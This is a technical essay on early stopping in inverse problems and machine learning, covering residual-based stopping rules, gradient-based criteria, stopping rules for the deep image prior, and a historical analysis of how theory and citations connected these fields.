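Blanchard and colleagues prove that the threshold $Ds^2$ achieves the optimal rate for signals whose best stopping point comes after component $\sqrt{D}$, provided that the singular values shrink no faster than a power of $i$. The rate still holds if the threshold is wrong by about $\sqrt{D}\,s^2$. With 10,000 components, that allows an error of only about 1 per cent in the noise variance. An estimate 5 per cent too high raises the threshold by $500s^2$, far more than the total squared error of the fitted data for the very smooth signal.

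The number of components, $D$, also matters, and users often choose it themselves. A finer grid can add components that are almost all noise, which makes the residual less informative. A coarser grid reduces this noise but may lose detail in a rough signal. If the singular values are $1/\sqrt{i}$ and $D$ is just large enough for signals with one derivative, a residual-based rule can adapt to signals with at most three derivatives.

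### Ways around the limit

Blanchard and colleagues suggest a two-step procedure. The user always computes somewhat more than $\sqrt{D}$ components and continues only if the residual is still above the threshold. Otherwise, the user applies a conventional criterion, such as Akaike's, to choose among the estimates already computed. This achieves the optimal rate for very smooth signals too, because the user can go back to an earlier estimate.

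In the simulations, they computed at least 329 components. At that point, the residual was already below the threshold in 994 of 1,000 experiments with the very smooth signal, about half of those with the smooth signal and none with the rough one. The second step clearly improved the results for the very smooth signal. The whole procedure was about 30 times faster than applying Akaike's criterion to all 10,000 components.

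For Landweber iteration, the threshold $Ds^2$ usually stopped training too early for all three signals. This happens because of partly recovered components, as in the earlier three-component example. A component with a filter factor of $f$ reduces the expected squared noise in the residual by $(2f - f^2)s^2$ but adds only $f^2s^2$ to the variance of the fitted data. The residual therefore reaches the threshold while the bias is still larger than the variance. For the rough signal, the rule stopped after about half the best number of steps, but this increased the error only slightly because the error curve was nearly flat there. Blanchard and colleagues found that a lower threshold worked much better in practice.

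They recommend running at least 51 iterations in this example, which is when the variance of the fitted data reaches the random variation in the residual. If the stopping rule is met at that point, the user chooses among the first 51 estimates by another method.

Another remedy is to smooth the residual before measuring it. Smoothing gives less weight to directions with small eigenvalues, where there is mostly noise. Celisse and Wahl (2020) analyse this for kernel methods in *Analyzing the discrepancy principle for kernelized spectral filter learning algorithms*, first with fixed and then with random inputs.

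Suppose we multiply the $i$th squared component of the residual in the 10,000-component example by $1/i$. The random variation falls from $141s^2$ to $1.8s^2$. A signal at component 30 contributes a thirtieth as much as before, but it now stands out once its square exceeds about $54s^2$ instead of $141s^2$. At component 300, the square must exceed about $540s^2$. Smoothing therefore helps with smooth targets, for which the ordinary residual works worst, but makes signal in the later components of rough targets harder to detect.

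*Early stopping for conjugate gradients in statistical inverse problems* extends the analysis of the ordinary residual to conjugate gradients, where the step that balances bias and variance is itself random.

### Neural networks without a validation set

Networks lack the fixed eigenvalues that these rules rely on, but each training example gives its own gradient. In *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, Mahsereci, Balles, Lassner and Hennig (2017) used the spread of these gradients to judge whether the average gradient still contains a signal.

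Let $\bar g_j$ be the average gradient for weight $j$ over $m$ examples, and $v_j$ the variance of the individual gradients. If the expected error on new examples had no slope in that direction, $\bar g_j$ would consist only of sampling error, with a variance of about $v_j/m$. For a network with $P$ weights, training stops when

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}\frac{m\,\bar g_j^2}{v_j} < 1.$$

If the gradients of 1,000 individual examples have a standard deviation of 2, their average has a standard error of 0.063. An average gradient of 0.19 would contribute about 9 to the sum, which is strong evidence that further training can still improve this weight. An average of 0.03 would contribute about 0.2.

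For linear regression with uncorrelated inputs, this rule is approximately the discrepancy principle. The gradient for each weight is proportional to one component of the residual, and dividing the squared gradient by the gradient's variance cancels the constant. The sum then compares the squared residual in the $P$ fitted directions with $Ps^2$. The rule estimates the noise from the scatter of the gradients, so the user need not supply it, but like the discrepancy principle it tends to stop early. If most weights have converged, their small contributions can also pull the average below 1 while a few important weights have yet to converge.

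Mahsereci and colleagues found that the rule worked for least-squares regression, logistic regression and neural networks. For networks, it lacks guarantees comparable to those for kernel methods, because the weights have already adapted to the examples whose gradients the rule uses.

More recent work on language models has not closed this gap. GradES also needs no validation set, but it detects when learning has slowed, which may not be when overfitting starts. The 2026 theory of fine-tuning addresses overfitting but does not provide a stopping rule that users can compute.

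## A neural network used on an inverse problem: the deep image prior

Removing noise from a photograph is an inverse problem, and a neural network can solve it without training on any other photographs. In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) took a type of network normally trained on large image collections, gave it random weights and fitted it to one degraded image. Partway through the fitting, the network's output was cleaner than that image.

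### Fitting a network to one image

The network is convolutional, which means that it applies the same small filters everywhere in the picture. It receives an array $z$ of random numbers, which stays fixed, and turns it into an image $f_\theta(z)$. Gradient descent adjusts the roughly two million weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$\|A f_\theta(z) - y^\delta\|^2.$$

To remove noise, the user leaves out $A$. For increasing an image's resolution, $A$ is the operation that shrinks the image, and for filling in missing pixels, it deletes those pixels.

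The network has enough weights to reproduce almost any image, including the noise. But Ulyanov and colleagues found that the error fell much faster when they fitted it to a photograph or a noisy version of it than when they fitted it to the same photograph with its pixels shuffled or to pure noise. They describe this as "high impedance to noise", and so they limited the number of steps. The outputs semi-converge, like the iterates of Landweber's method.

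Researchers usually measure image quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is $10\log_{10}(\text{peak}^2/\text{MSE})$ decibels (dB), where the peak is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error. A gain of 3 dB halves the MSE, and a gain of 10 dB cuts it to a tenth.

Ulyanov and colleagues tested the method on nine colour pictures with noise of standard deviation 25 on a scale from 0 to 255, a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 20.2 dB. After 1,800 steps the output averaged 29.22 dB, so the squared error was about an eighth of that in the noisy pictures. Averaging the outputs of recent steps raised this ratio to 30.43 dB, and averaging over two runs as well raised it to 31.00 dB. CBM3D, a popular method that also needs no training, reached 31.42 dB. In another example, the network had removed most of the compression artefacts from a JPEG image after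 2,400 steps, but reproduced them after 50,000.

The late decline can be severe. In *Deep Image Prior for Computed Tomography Reconstruction*, Arridge, Denker and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a walnut from real X-ray measurements taken at 60 angles. The output peaked at 28.58 dB after 1,282 steps but fell to 17.55 dB by the end of the run, with a squared error nearly 13 times as large as at the peak. A conventional reconstruction with a total variation penalty, which discourages differences between neighbouring pixels, reached 26.88 dB. The network therefore did better only if training stopped reasonably close to the peak.

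### No validation set and often no noise level

*Early Stopping for Deep Image Prior* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains that the familiar stopping rules are hard to use here because there is only one degraded image and no separate validation set. In the paper's denoising tests, holding out some of the image's pixels for validation worked about as well as the paper's own stopping rule. It failed at blind deblurring, where the blur is unknown and must be estimated along with the image. With low noise, holding out a tenth of the pixels gave 18.87 dB, compared with 28.54 dB for the paper's rule. Blurring mixes neighbouring pixels, so the held-out pixels are not independent of the rest, and removing them also loses information.

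The discrepancy principle requires the noise level, which users often do not know for real photographs. Jo, Chun and Choi (2021), in *Rethinking Deep Image Prior for Denoising*, proposed a stopping rule for Gaussian noise that also requires the noise variance. It tracks the network's effective degrees of freedom, the nonlinear counterpart of the sum of the filter factors. Wang and colleagues compared this rule with their method on a standard set of photographs. When the noise had a standard deviation of 15, the rule reached 31.4 dB and their method 28.7 dB. At a standard deviation of 50, the rule reached 21.1 dB, even with the correct variance, and their method 24.2 dB.

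Wang and colleagues found nothing in the fitting-error curve that marked the best step. Programs that rate an image's quality without using the original sometimes selected outputs more than 10 dB below the best one. A fixed number of steps is also unreliable, because the best step varies widely between images and tasks.

### Stopping when the output varies least

Their own rule uses only the sequence of outputs. If $x_k$ is the output after $k$ steps, the variance over a window of $W$ outputs is

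$$\mathrm{VAR}(k) = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{w=0}^{W-1}\left\|x_{k+w} - \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=0}^{W-1}x_{k+i}\right\|^2.$$

The variance is high at first because the image is changing quickly. Successive images should differ little near the best output, then differ more once the network starts to fit the noise. The user therefore keeps the output where the variance is lowest. By default, the window covers 100 outputs and the patience is 1,000 steps.

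Wang and colleagues tested the rule on several problems. The gap in the table is the average difference in PSNR between the best output and the one the rule selected.

| Problem | PSNR of selected output | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in 1,024 real photographs | 34.04 dB | 0.92 dB |
| Noise in 100 other real photographs | 36.83 dB | 1.26 dB |
| Doubling the resolution, Gaussian noise | 22.11 dB | 0.77 dB |
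| Doubling the resolution, black and white specks | 26.77 dB | 1.51 dB |
| Filling in half the pixels, 11 images | 23.83 dB | 0.47 dB |
| 30 magnetic resonance (MRI) scans | 32.63 dB | 0.23 dB |

A gap of 0.92 dB means a squared error about 24 per cent above the minimum. The gap was below 2 dB for more than 95 per cent of the 1,024 photographs.

The rule fails when the minimum of the variance and the best output come at different times. This often happens with finely detailed images, such as "Baboon", a standard test picture of a monkey's face and fur. The variance reaches its first major minimum while the network is still recovering the detail. With some variants of the method, the variance has several minima and the rule may stop at the wrong one. Lowering the learning rate helped in these cases.

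On the walnut, the rule selected the output from step 2,189, about 900 steps too late. That output had a PSNR of 26.10 dB, 2.5 dB below the peak and also below that of the conventional reconstruction.

### The network's own singular directions

Why does the network recover the picture before the noise? The usual explanation replaces the network by a linear approximation around its initial weights $\theta_0$:

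$$f_\theta(z) \approx f_{\theta_0}(z) + J(\theta - \theta_0).$$

The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, records how much each pixel changes when each weight changes slightly. As Arridge and colleagues show, gradient descent on the weights then changes the image according to

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \omega JJ^{\top}A^{\top}(y^\delta - Ax_k).$$

This is Strand's 1974 iteration with $D = \omega JJ^{\top}$, except that the shaping operator comes from the network's design. For noise removal, $A$ is the identity, and the filter factors are those of Landweber iteration with the singular values of $J$. In other problems, $J$ and $A$ generally have different singular directions, so the iteration no longer splits into a separate equation for each component.

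In *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators*, Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2019) worked out these directions for a two-layer network. They are approximately sine and cosine waves, and the slowly varying waves have the largest singular values. Most of the content of a photograph is in the slowly varying waves, while random noise is spread evenly over all of them. Gradient descent therefore recovers most of the photograph before it fits much of the noise. Fine detail, such as the baboon's fur, lies in directions that are recovered slowly, which also contain much of the noise.

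The preference for slow waves comes from upsampling, in which the network enlarges a coarse image by interpolating between its pixels with a fixed filter. When Heckel and Soltanolkotabi used a network with trainable filters instead, it fitted an image only slightly faster than noise, and the difference disappeared as they added weights.

They also proved an error bound for early stopping. If the true image consists of the $p$ slowest of $n$ waves, the noise remaining at a suitable stopping point has at most about $2p/n$ of its original squared size. For an image made of the slowest 5 per cent, that is a tenth. The bound has two further terms, one for signal that the network has not yet recovered and one for the error of the linear approximation. To keep the second below a tenth of the size of the data, the proof requires $10^8$ channels per pixel, multiplied by a constant. (A channel is one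 of the parallel images that the network combines.)

Real networks are far smaller and have more layers than those in the theory. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi therefore examined a four-layer network with 64 channels per layer, fitted to a one-dimensional signal. Its leading singular directions stayed close to slow waves for 3,500 steps, but the directions with small singular values did not resemble the theory's fast waves. This suggests the order of recovery still holds for such networks even where the exact formulas do not. Most users also train with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, and Arridge and colleagues point out that the linear approximation then no longer holds.

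When the noise level is known, the linear approximation can justify the discrepancy principle. Jahn and Jin (2024) proved in *Early Stopping of Untrained Convolutional Neural Networks* that, for a very wide two-layer network trained by gradient descent, the principle gives the optimal error rate with high probability, and that this rate is comparable to that of Landweber iteration. They assume that $J$ and $A$ share their singular directions on average over the random initial weights, which can hold for a uniform blur. The required width contains a factor of $2^{35}$, or about 34 billion, and the thirteenth power of the maximum number of steps. In their experiments, fairly small networks behaved as the theory predicts.

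The same approximation does not explain the variance rule. In Landweber iteration with a small enough step size, each step changes a component by less than the step before. Wang and colleagues proved that the windowed variance of the linearised network therefore falls throughout training, even while the network is fitting noise. The survey *Understanding Untrained Deep Models for Inverse Problems* (2025) calls this the theorem's main insight. Wang and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the variance that falls and then rises, but the variance need not follow the bound. The minimum they observed in the variance must depend on something the linear model omits. One candidate is the Adam optimiser, because its steps do not shrink in proportion to the gradient.

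### Validation against a second noisy copy

The newest stopping rules are again based on validation. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior*, start from the case of two photographs of the same scene with independent noise. The user fits the network to the first and compares each output with the second. On average, the squared difference equals the output's true squared error plus the noise variance. If the true error is 40, 15 and 25 at three steps and the noise variance is 100, the comparison gives about 140, 115 and 125. Both the true error and the comparison are lowest at the second step, so the user can find the best step without knowing the variance. One extra photograph is enough because the comparison averages over many pixels.

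Users rarely have a second photograph, so Huang and colleagues propose three substitutes:

- For a colour image, compare one colour channel of the output with a different channel of the noisy image. The rule picks the two channels that look most alike.
- For a greyscale image, leave about 2 per cent of the pixels out of the fitting and measure the error on those.
- Make two extra copies of the image by adding fresh noise to it twice. The network learns to reproduce one copy alongside the original, and the user compares that output with the other copy.

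A substitute works less well the more noise it shares with the image used for fitting. Huang and colleagues analyse this in a simple model in which the network has already recovered the signal and is gradually fitting the noise. If the shared noise has a tenth of the variance of the rest, the difference between the network's output and the substitute is smallest when the network has fitted a fraction $0.1/(0.1 + 1)$, or 9 per cent, of the noise. Stopping there gives a squared error of less than 1 per cent of the noise variance. If all the noise is shared, the difference keeps shrinking until the network has fitted all of it. The first substitute would therefore fail on images with identical noise in every colour channel, which Heckel and Soltanolkotabi used in one of their tests.

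The table compares the gaps of the variance rule and the new rules. Urban100 is a collection of pictures of buildings, and T2 and PD are two types of MRI scan. Poisson noise is stronger in brighter areas.

| Images and noise | Substitute | Variance rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban100, Gaussian | Colour channels | 2.75 dB | 0.18 dB |
| Urban100, Poisson | Colour channels | 2.94 dB | 0.19 dB |
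| T2, Gaussian | Held-out pixels | 2.67 dB | 0.16 dB |
| T2, Poisson | Held-out pixels | 7.56 dB | 3.05 dB |
| PD, Poisson | Held-out pixels | 2.93 dB | 4.49 dB |
| T2, Poisson | Added noise | 6.41 dB | 1.42 dB |

Held-out pixels are unreliable under Poisson noise, and on the PD scans they did worse than the variance rule. Adding noise worked better. This version uses the average frequency of the difference between the output and the second copy, instead of the squared difference, and stops when that average peaks.

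The comparison probably puts the variance rule at a disadvantage. Huang and colleagues used a window of 1,000 outputs, ten times the default, and for this table they ran the variance rule on networks trained as the new rules require. In a smaller test on colour images with Gaussian noise, where each rule used its own training procedure, the gaps were 1.07 dB for the variance rule and 0.17 dB for the colour-channel rule.

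### Making the late decline smaller

Another approach is to change the method so that the stopping step matters less. Arridge and colleagues compared several such changes on the walnut. The table gives the PSNR in dB at the best step, at the step chosen by the variance rule and at the end of the run.

| Method | Best | Variance rule | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 28.58 | 26.10 | 17.55 |
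| Conventional reconstruction as input | 28.61 | 28.04 | 17.61 |
| Total variation penalty | 28.66 | 28.27 | 26.59 |
| Self-guidance | 28.83 | 26.11 | 28.82 |
| Trained denoiser | 30.98 | 30.97 | 30.97 |

Replacing the random input with a conventional reconstruction made the variance rule much more accurate but did not prevent the decline. The penalty removed most of the decline. Self-guidance adjusts the input as well as the weights and averages the outputs for several noisy versions of the input. It almost eliminated the decline but took nearly eight times as many steps to reach its peak.

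The last method alternates between fitting the measurements and cleaning the output with a second network, pre-trained to remove noise. It gave the best image, and the image quality hardly declined. But the second network needs a collection of training images, which the deep image prior was meant to avoid.

Arridge and colleagues chose the penalty strengths and other settings that gave the highest PSNR, which requires knowing the true image. Without that image, a user must still choose the penalty strength, and Wang and colleagues warn that the right strength depends on the type and level of the noise.

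## Whether theory was missing between the 1970s and the 2000s

Statistical papers on early stopping often open with a short history. Raskutti and colleagues trace the idea to the 1970s and to Landweber iteration. They write that neural network users adopted it widely, with support from intuitive arguments about bias and variance, but that it had little theoretical justification before the 1990s. In their account, later work on boosting, kernel methods and similar algorithms provided that justification. Wei and colleagues repeat this history in outline.

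The repetition adds little evidence, because Martin Wainwright is an author of both papers. For older work, both cite Strand's 1974 paper, Anderssen and Prenter's 1981 paper and Wahba's 1987 chapter. Both reference lists mistakenly give "singular value expansion" instead of "singular-function expansion" in Strand's title. Both also name the editors of the book containing Wahba's chapter as M. Engl and G. Groetsch instead of Heinz Engl and Charles Groetsch. The entries probably came from a shared bibliography file.

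The three older works do not fit the history well either. Only Strand's dates from the 1970s, and Anderssen and Prenter's contains a theorem that identifies Strand's version of Landweber iteration with a Wiener filter, the kind of result that was supposedly missing. Raskutti and colleagues cite works from 1997 to 2011 as theoretical justification. Their list omits the analyses of stopped networks that Baldi and Chauvin, Wang and colleagues, and Amari and colleagues published earlier in the 1990s.

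### Four settings, four answers

Whether theory was missing depends on the kind of noise, on whether the inputs are random, and on what the user is fitting.

| Setting | Who answered it, and when | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of bounded size | Defrise and De Mol, 1987, perhaps others in the 1970s | How fast the error shrinks if nothing is known about the solution's smoothness |
| Random noise, given inputs | Wahba, 1980 (a rule); Bühlmann and Yu, 2003 (the best rate); Raskutti and colleagues, 2013 (a computable rule with that rate) | Rules that adapt to every degree of smoothness |
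| Random inputs | Wang and colleagues, 1994 (fixed number of weights); Yao and colleagues and Bauer and colleagues, 2007 (kernel spaces) | In 2007, the best rate for targets outside the kernel space |
| Multilayer networks | Amari and colleagues, 1997 (many examples per weight); Jahn and Jin, 2024 (extremely wide networks) | A computable rule with a guarantee for ordinary networks and few examples |

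For noise of bounded size, theory did exist in this period, contrary to the usual history. By 1989, when Morgan and Bourlard presented their speech network, a stopping rule and an argument for it had already been published for linear equations with a known noise level. The extension to nonlinear equations followed in 1995. *Regularization of Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2025) gives the modern form of the nonlinear result, in which the stopped iterates converge to a solution as the noise goes to zero. It also notes that convergence can be arbitrarily slow, as with any other regularisation method. Guaranteeing a rate therefore requires an assumption about the solution, and the statisticians of the 2000s also needed one.

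For random noise, theory was partly missing. Wahba had a usable criterion by 1980, but proofs of how well a stopped estimate performs came much later. One such proof, in *A Statistical view of Iterative Methods for Linear Inverse Problems* (2005), bounds the mean squared error of the selected Landweber estimate by roughly the smallest error of any estimate in the sequence, plus a remainder of order $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of observations. The extra error from not knowing the best step therefore shrinks as $n$ grows.

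The discrepancy principle took longer still to analyse for random noise, because its classical proofs assume bounded noise. *EarlyStopping* summarises recent results showing that, with random noise, the principle stops Landweber iteration near the step where bias and variance balance in the fitted data. For a certain class of signals, the reconstruction error when it stops is at most a constant times the error at the step where bias and variance balance in the reconstruction itself.

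The claim that theory was missing is most accurate for random inputs. In a classical inverse problem the operator is known, so researchers had not needed to study an operator made random by the training inputs. Wang and colleagues covered models with a fixed number of weights, but a kernel space can have infinitely many dimensions. Yao and colleagues mention Caponnetto's suggestion that, for targets outside the kernel space, additional inputs without outputs might make the best rate attainable, presumably because they improve the estimate of the operator.

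### What remains open for networks

For multilayer networks, the gap in theory did not close in the 2000s. The theory of that decade did not cover them, and most later guarantees require networks far wider than anyone trains. Prechelt had earlier compared stopping criteria by experiment because, he said, there was no suitable mathematical analysis.

One part of the problem did have a theory. If the validation examples are independent of the training examples, it does not matter how complicated the network is, because each saved set of weights is simply a fixed predictor to be tested on fresh data. Raskutti and colleagues cite a 1979 paper by Devroye and Wagner with error bounds for held-out data that hold whatever the distribution of the data. The simplest bound of this type follows from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. With $v$ validation examples and $N$ checks, all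 $N$ measured misclassification rates lie within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/p)}{2v}}$$

of the true rates, except with probability $p$. The weights with the lowest measured rate are then at most twice this distance from the best weights among those checked.

With 10,000 validation examples, 100 checks and $p = 0.05$, the distance is 2.0 percentage points, so the chosen weights are at most 4.1 points worse than the best. With 54 validation examples, as in Prechelt's glass problem, and 80 checks, the distance is 27 points, and the guarantee is too loose to be useful. The bound also doesn't cover weights that training has not reached yet, so it can't be used to predict whether a better minimum lies ahead, as Prechelt's criteria and the patience rule try to do.

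### What the reference lists prove

A citation shows that an author at least knew of a work by the time of publication, but a missing citation is much weaker evidence that the author did not.

Prechelt's chapter has 25 references and Caruana and colleagues' paper has 13, none of them on inverse problems. But Caruana and colleagues, who had only seven pages, also leave out Morgan and Bourlard, Prechelt, Wang and colleagues, and Amari and colleagues, all of whom wrote about early stopping in neural networks. Their reference list is therefore poor evidence of what they knew about inverse problems.

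Both reference lists do include the 1992 paper by Geman and colleagues, which draws a comparison to emission tomography. Prechelt recommends it for understanding why early stopping works. He and Caruana were therefore one reference away from the older field. The lists do not show whether they noticed the comparison or thought it useful for their own questions.

Yao and colleagues' citations have the opposite gap. They cite Wahba, Fleming, and the standard textbook by Engl, Hanke and Neubauer, *Regularization of Inverse Problems*, but none of the papers on early stopping in neural networks, not even the mathematical analyses, some of which concerned linear models much like their own.

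In their acknowledgements, they thank Wahba "for pointing out her early work on this topic". At least part of the connection to the older literature therefore reached them through personal contact, and they probably did not know all of that literature when they began. They trace early stopping in statistics back "at least" to Wahba's 1987 chapter, which appeared seven years after her technical report on the same idea.

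Finnoff and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Bühlmann and Yu all claimed that their results were new, and all overlooked close predecessors. They probably did not know the earlier work, or did not recognise it as the same thing. Their claims are stronger evidence of this than missing citations are, because each group had at least considered whether its result was new.

Terminology may explain some of this. Clason notes that Landweber iteration is also known as Richardson iteration, and *A Statistical view of Iterative Methods for Linear Inverse Problems* gives "method of simple iteration" as another common name. In statistics it reappeared as L2Boost, and neural network users knew it as gradient descent. Fleming called stopping it "truncated iteration", Sjoberg and Ljung called it "stopped minimization", and the group at Siemens called it "stopped training". Someone who searched a library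 catalogue for one of these terms would have missed most of the others. By 2016, Blanchard and colleagues could mention in passing that gradient descent is called Landweber iteration in this context.

### Earlier bridges

Some researchers connected inverse problems and neural networks before 2000, mostly through penalties. In 1990, Tomaso Poggio and Federico Girosi treated learning from examples as the ill-posed problem of reconstructing a smooth surface from scattered points. They solved it with a Tikhonov-type penalty and showed that the solution has the form of a network with one hidden unit per example. Their work brought penalty-based regularisation into neural network research, but not Landweber's iterative alternative. Amari and colleagues cite Poggio and Girosi in their discussion of early stopping and regularisers.

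Sjoberg and Ljung came closer, because they compared stopping and penalties directly. Yet they introduced the benefit of stopping before the minimum with the words "somewhat surprisingly", although it would not have surprised a reader of Strand or Wahba.

Statisticians also had a stopped iteration, partial least squares, which is popular in chemistry for data with many correlated measurements. With a single output, its estimate with $k$ components equals the result of $k$ steps of conjugate gradients from zero. Users therefore decide when to stop by choosing the number of components, usually by cross-validation.

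### Sarle's answer to the statisticians

Many neural network users in the 1990s learned statistics from a list of frequently asked questions that Warren Sarle, of the software company SAS Institute, maintained for an internet discussion group. Sarle noted in a late edition, *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 3 of 7* (2002), that users often trained networks with many times more weights than examples. One book discussed a network with 16,219 weights and 50 training examples. Early stopping made this possible, and the only major decision left to the user was what share of the examples to hold out.

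According to Sarle, statisticians tended to be sceptical of early stopping because splitting the sample meant that neither training nor validation used all of it, which seemed wasteful, and because the usual statistical theory did not apply. He replied that recent progress had addressed both concerns, and cited Wang's 1994 doctoral thesis. But the published method of Wang and colleagues assumes fixed hidden units, so it did not resolve these concerns for the large multilayer networks Sarle had described.

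He also mentioned a result that holds for every linear model with noise: some amount of ridge regression always lowers the expected error, and something similar is true of early stopping. The reason is visible in a single direction. Let $x$ be the true component, $v$ the variance of the fully inverted estimate, and $1 - \varepsilon$ the filter factor when training stops. Compared with convergence, the expected squared error changes by

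$$-2\varepsilon v + \varepsilon^2(x^2 + v).$$

For small $\varepsilon$ the first term dominates, so stopping slightly before convergence reduces the error. In the two-pixel camera, with $x = 2$ and $v = 1$, the change is negative if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.4. Stopping at any point from step 92 onwards is therefore better on average than running to convergence.

If the true difference between the pixels were 10 instead of 2, the improvement would not begin until step 391, so the photographer cannot use the result to work out which steps are safe. Sarle made the same point about ridge regression: no formula based on the training data is guaranteed to give a penalty weight that improves generalisation. One could therefore prove that a good stopping point exists without knowing how to find it. This may be why he counted early stopping among the methods with a "well-understood theory", yet called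 the rules of thumb for dividing the data "no more than folklore". The only systematic results he knew of were his own, for networks with a single input.

He dismissed the theory of Amari and colleagues, which gives a formula for dividing the data, because it assumes that training is equally likely to approach its end point from any direction. He thought this error completely invalidated the results. He was right that the assumption is unrealistic, since gradient descent converges faster along steep directions and so tends to approach the end point along the flattest one.

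But the conclusion probably still holds, because the calculation needs only the angle between the path and the final miss to be random. With many examples, the miss points in a random direction, so the angle is random even if the path always arrives from the same side. The simulations also supported the formula when there were more than about 30 examples per weight, the ratio at which Sarle considered serious overfitting unlikely, though he gave no source for the figure.

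### The textbook version

The textbooks later generations learned from mostly covered the connection between early stopping and weight decay. Bishop's *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition* (1995) presents early stopping as a way to limit a network's effective complexity, with much the same effect as weight decay. In *Deep Learning* (2016), Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville credit this argument to Bishop and to Sjöberg and Ljung, then derive the approximate rule $\alpha = 1/(\omega k)$, which also links Landweber's filter to Tikhonov's.

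Goodfellow and colleagues note that other academic communities call the squared penalty ridge regression or Tikhonov regularisation. Their section on early stopping gives no older name for the iteration, and it refers readers to work from 1995 but not to Landweber, Strand or Wahba.
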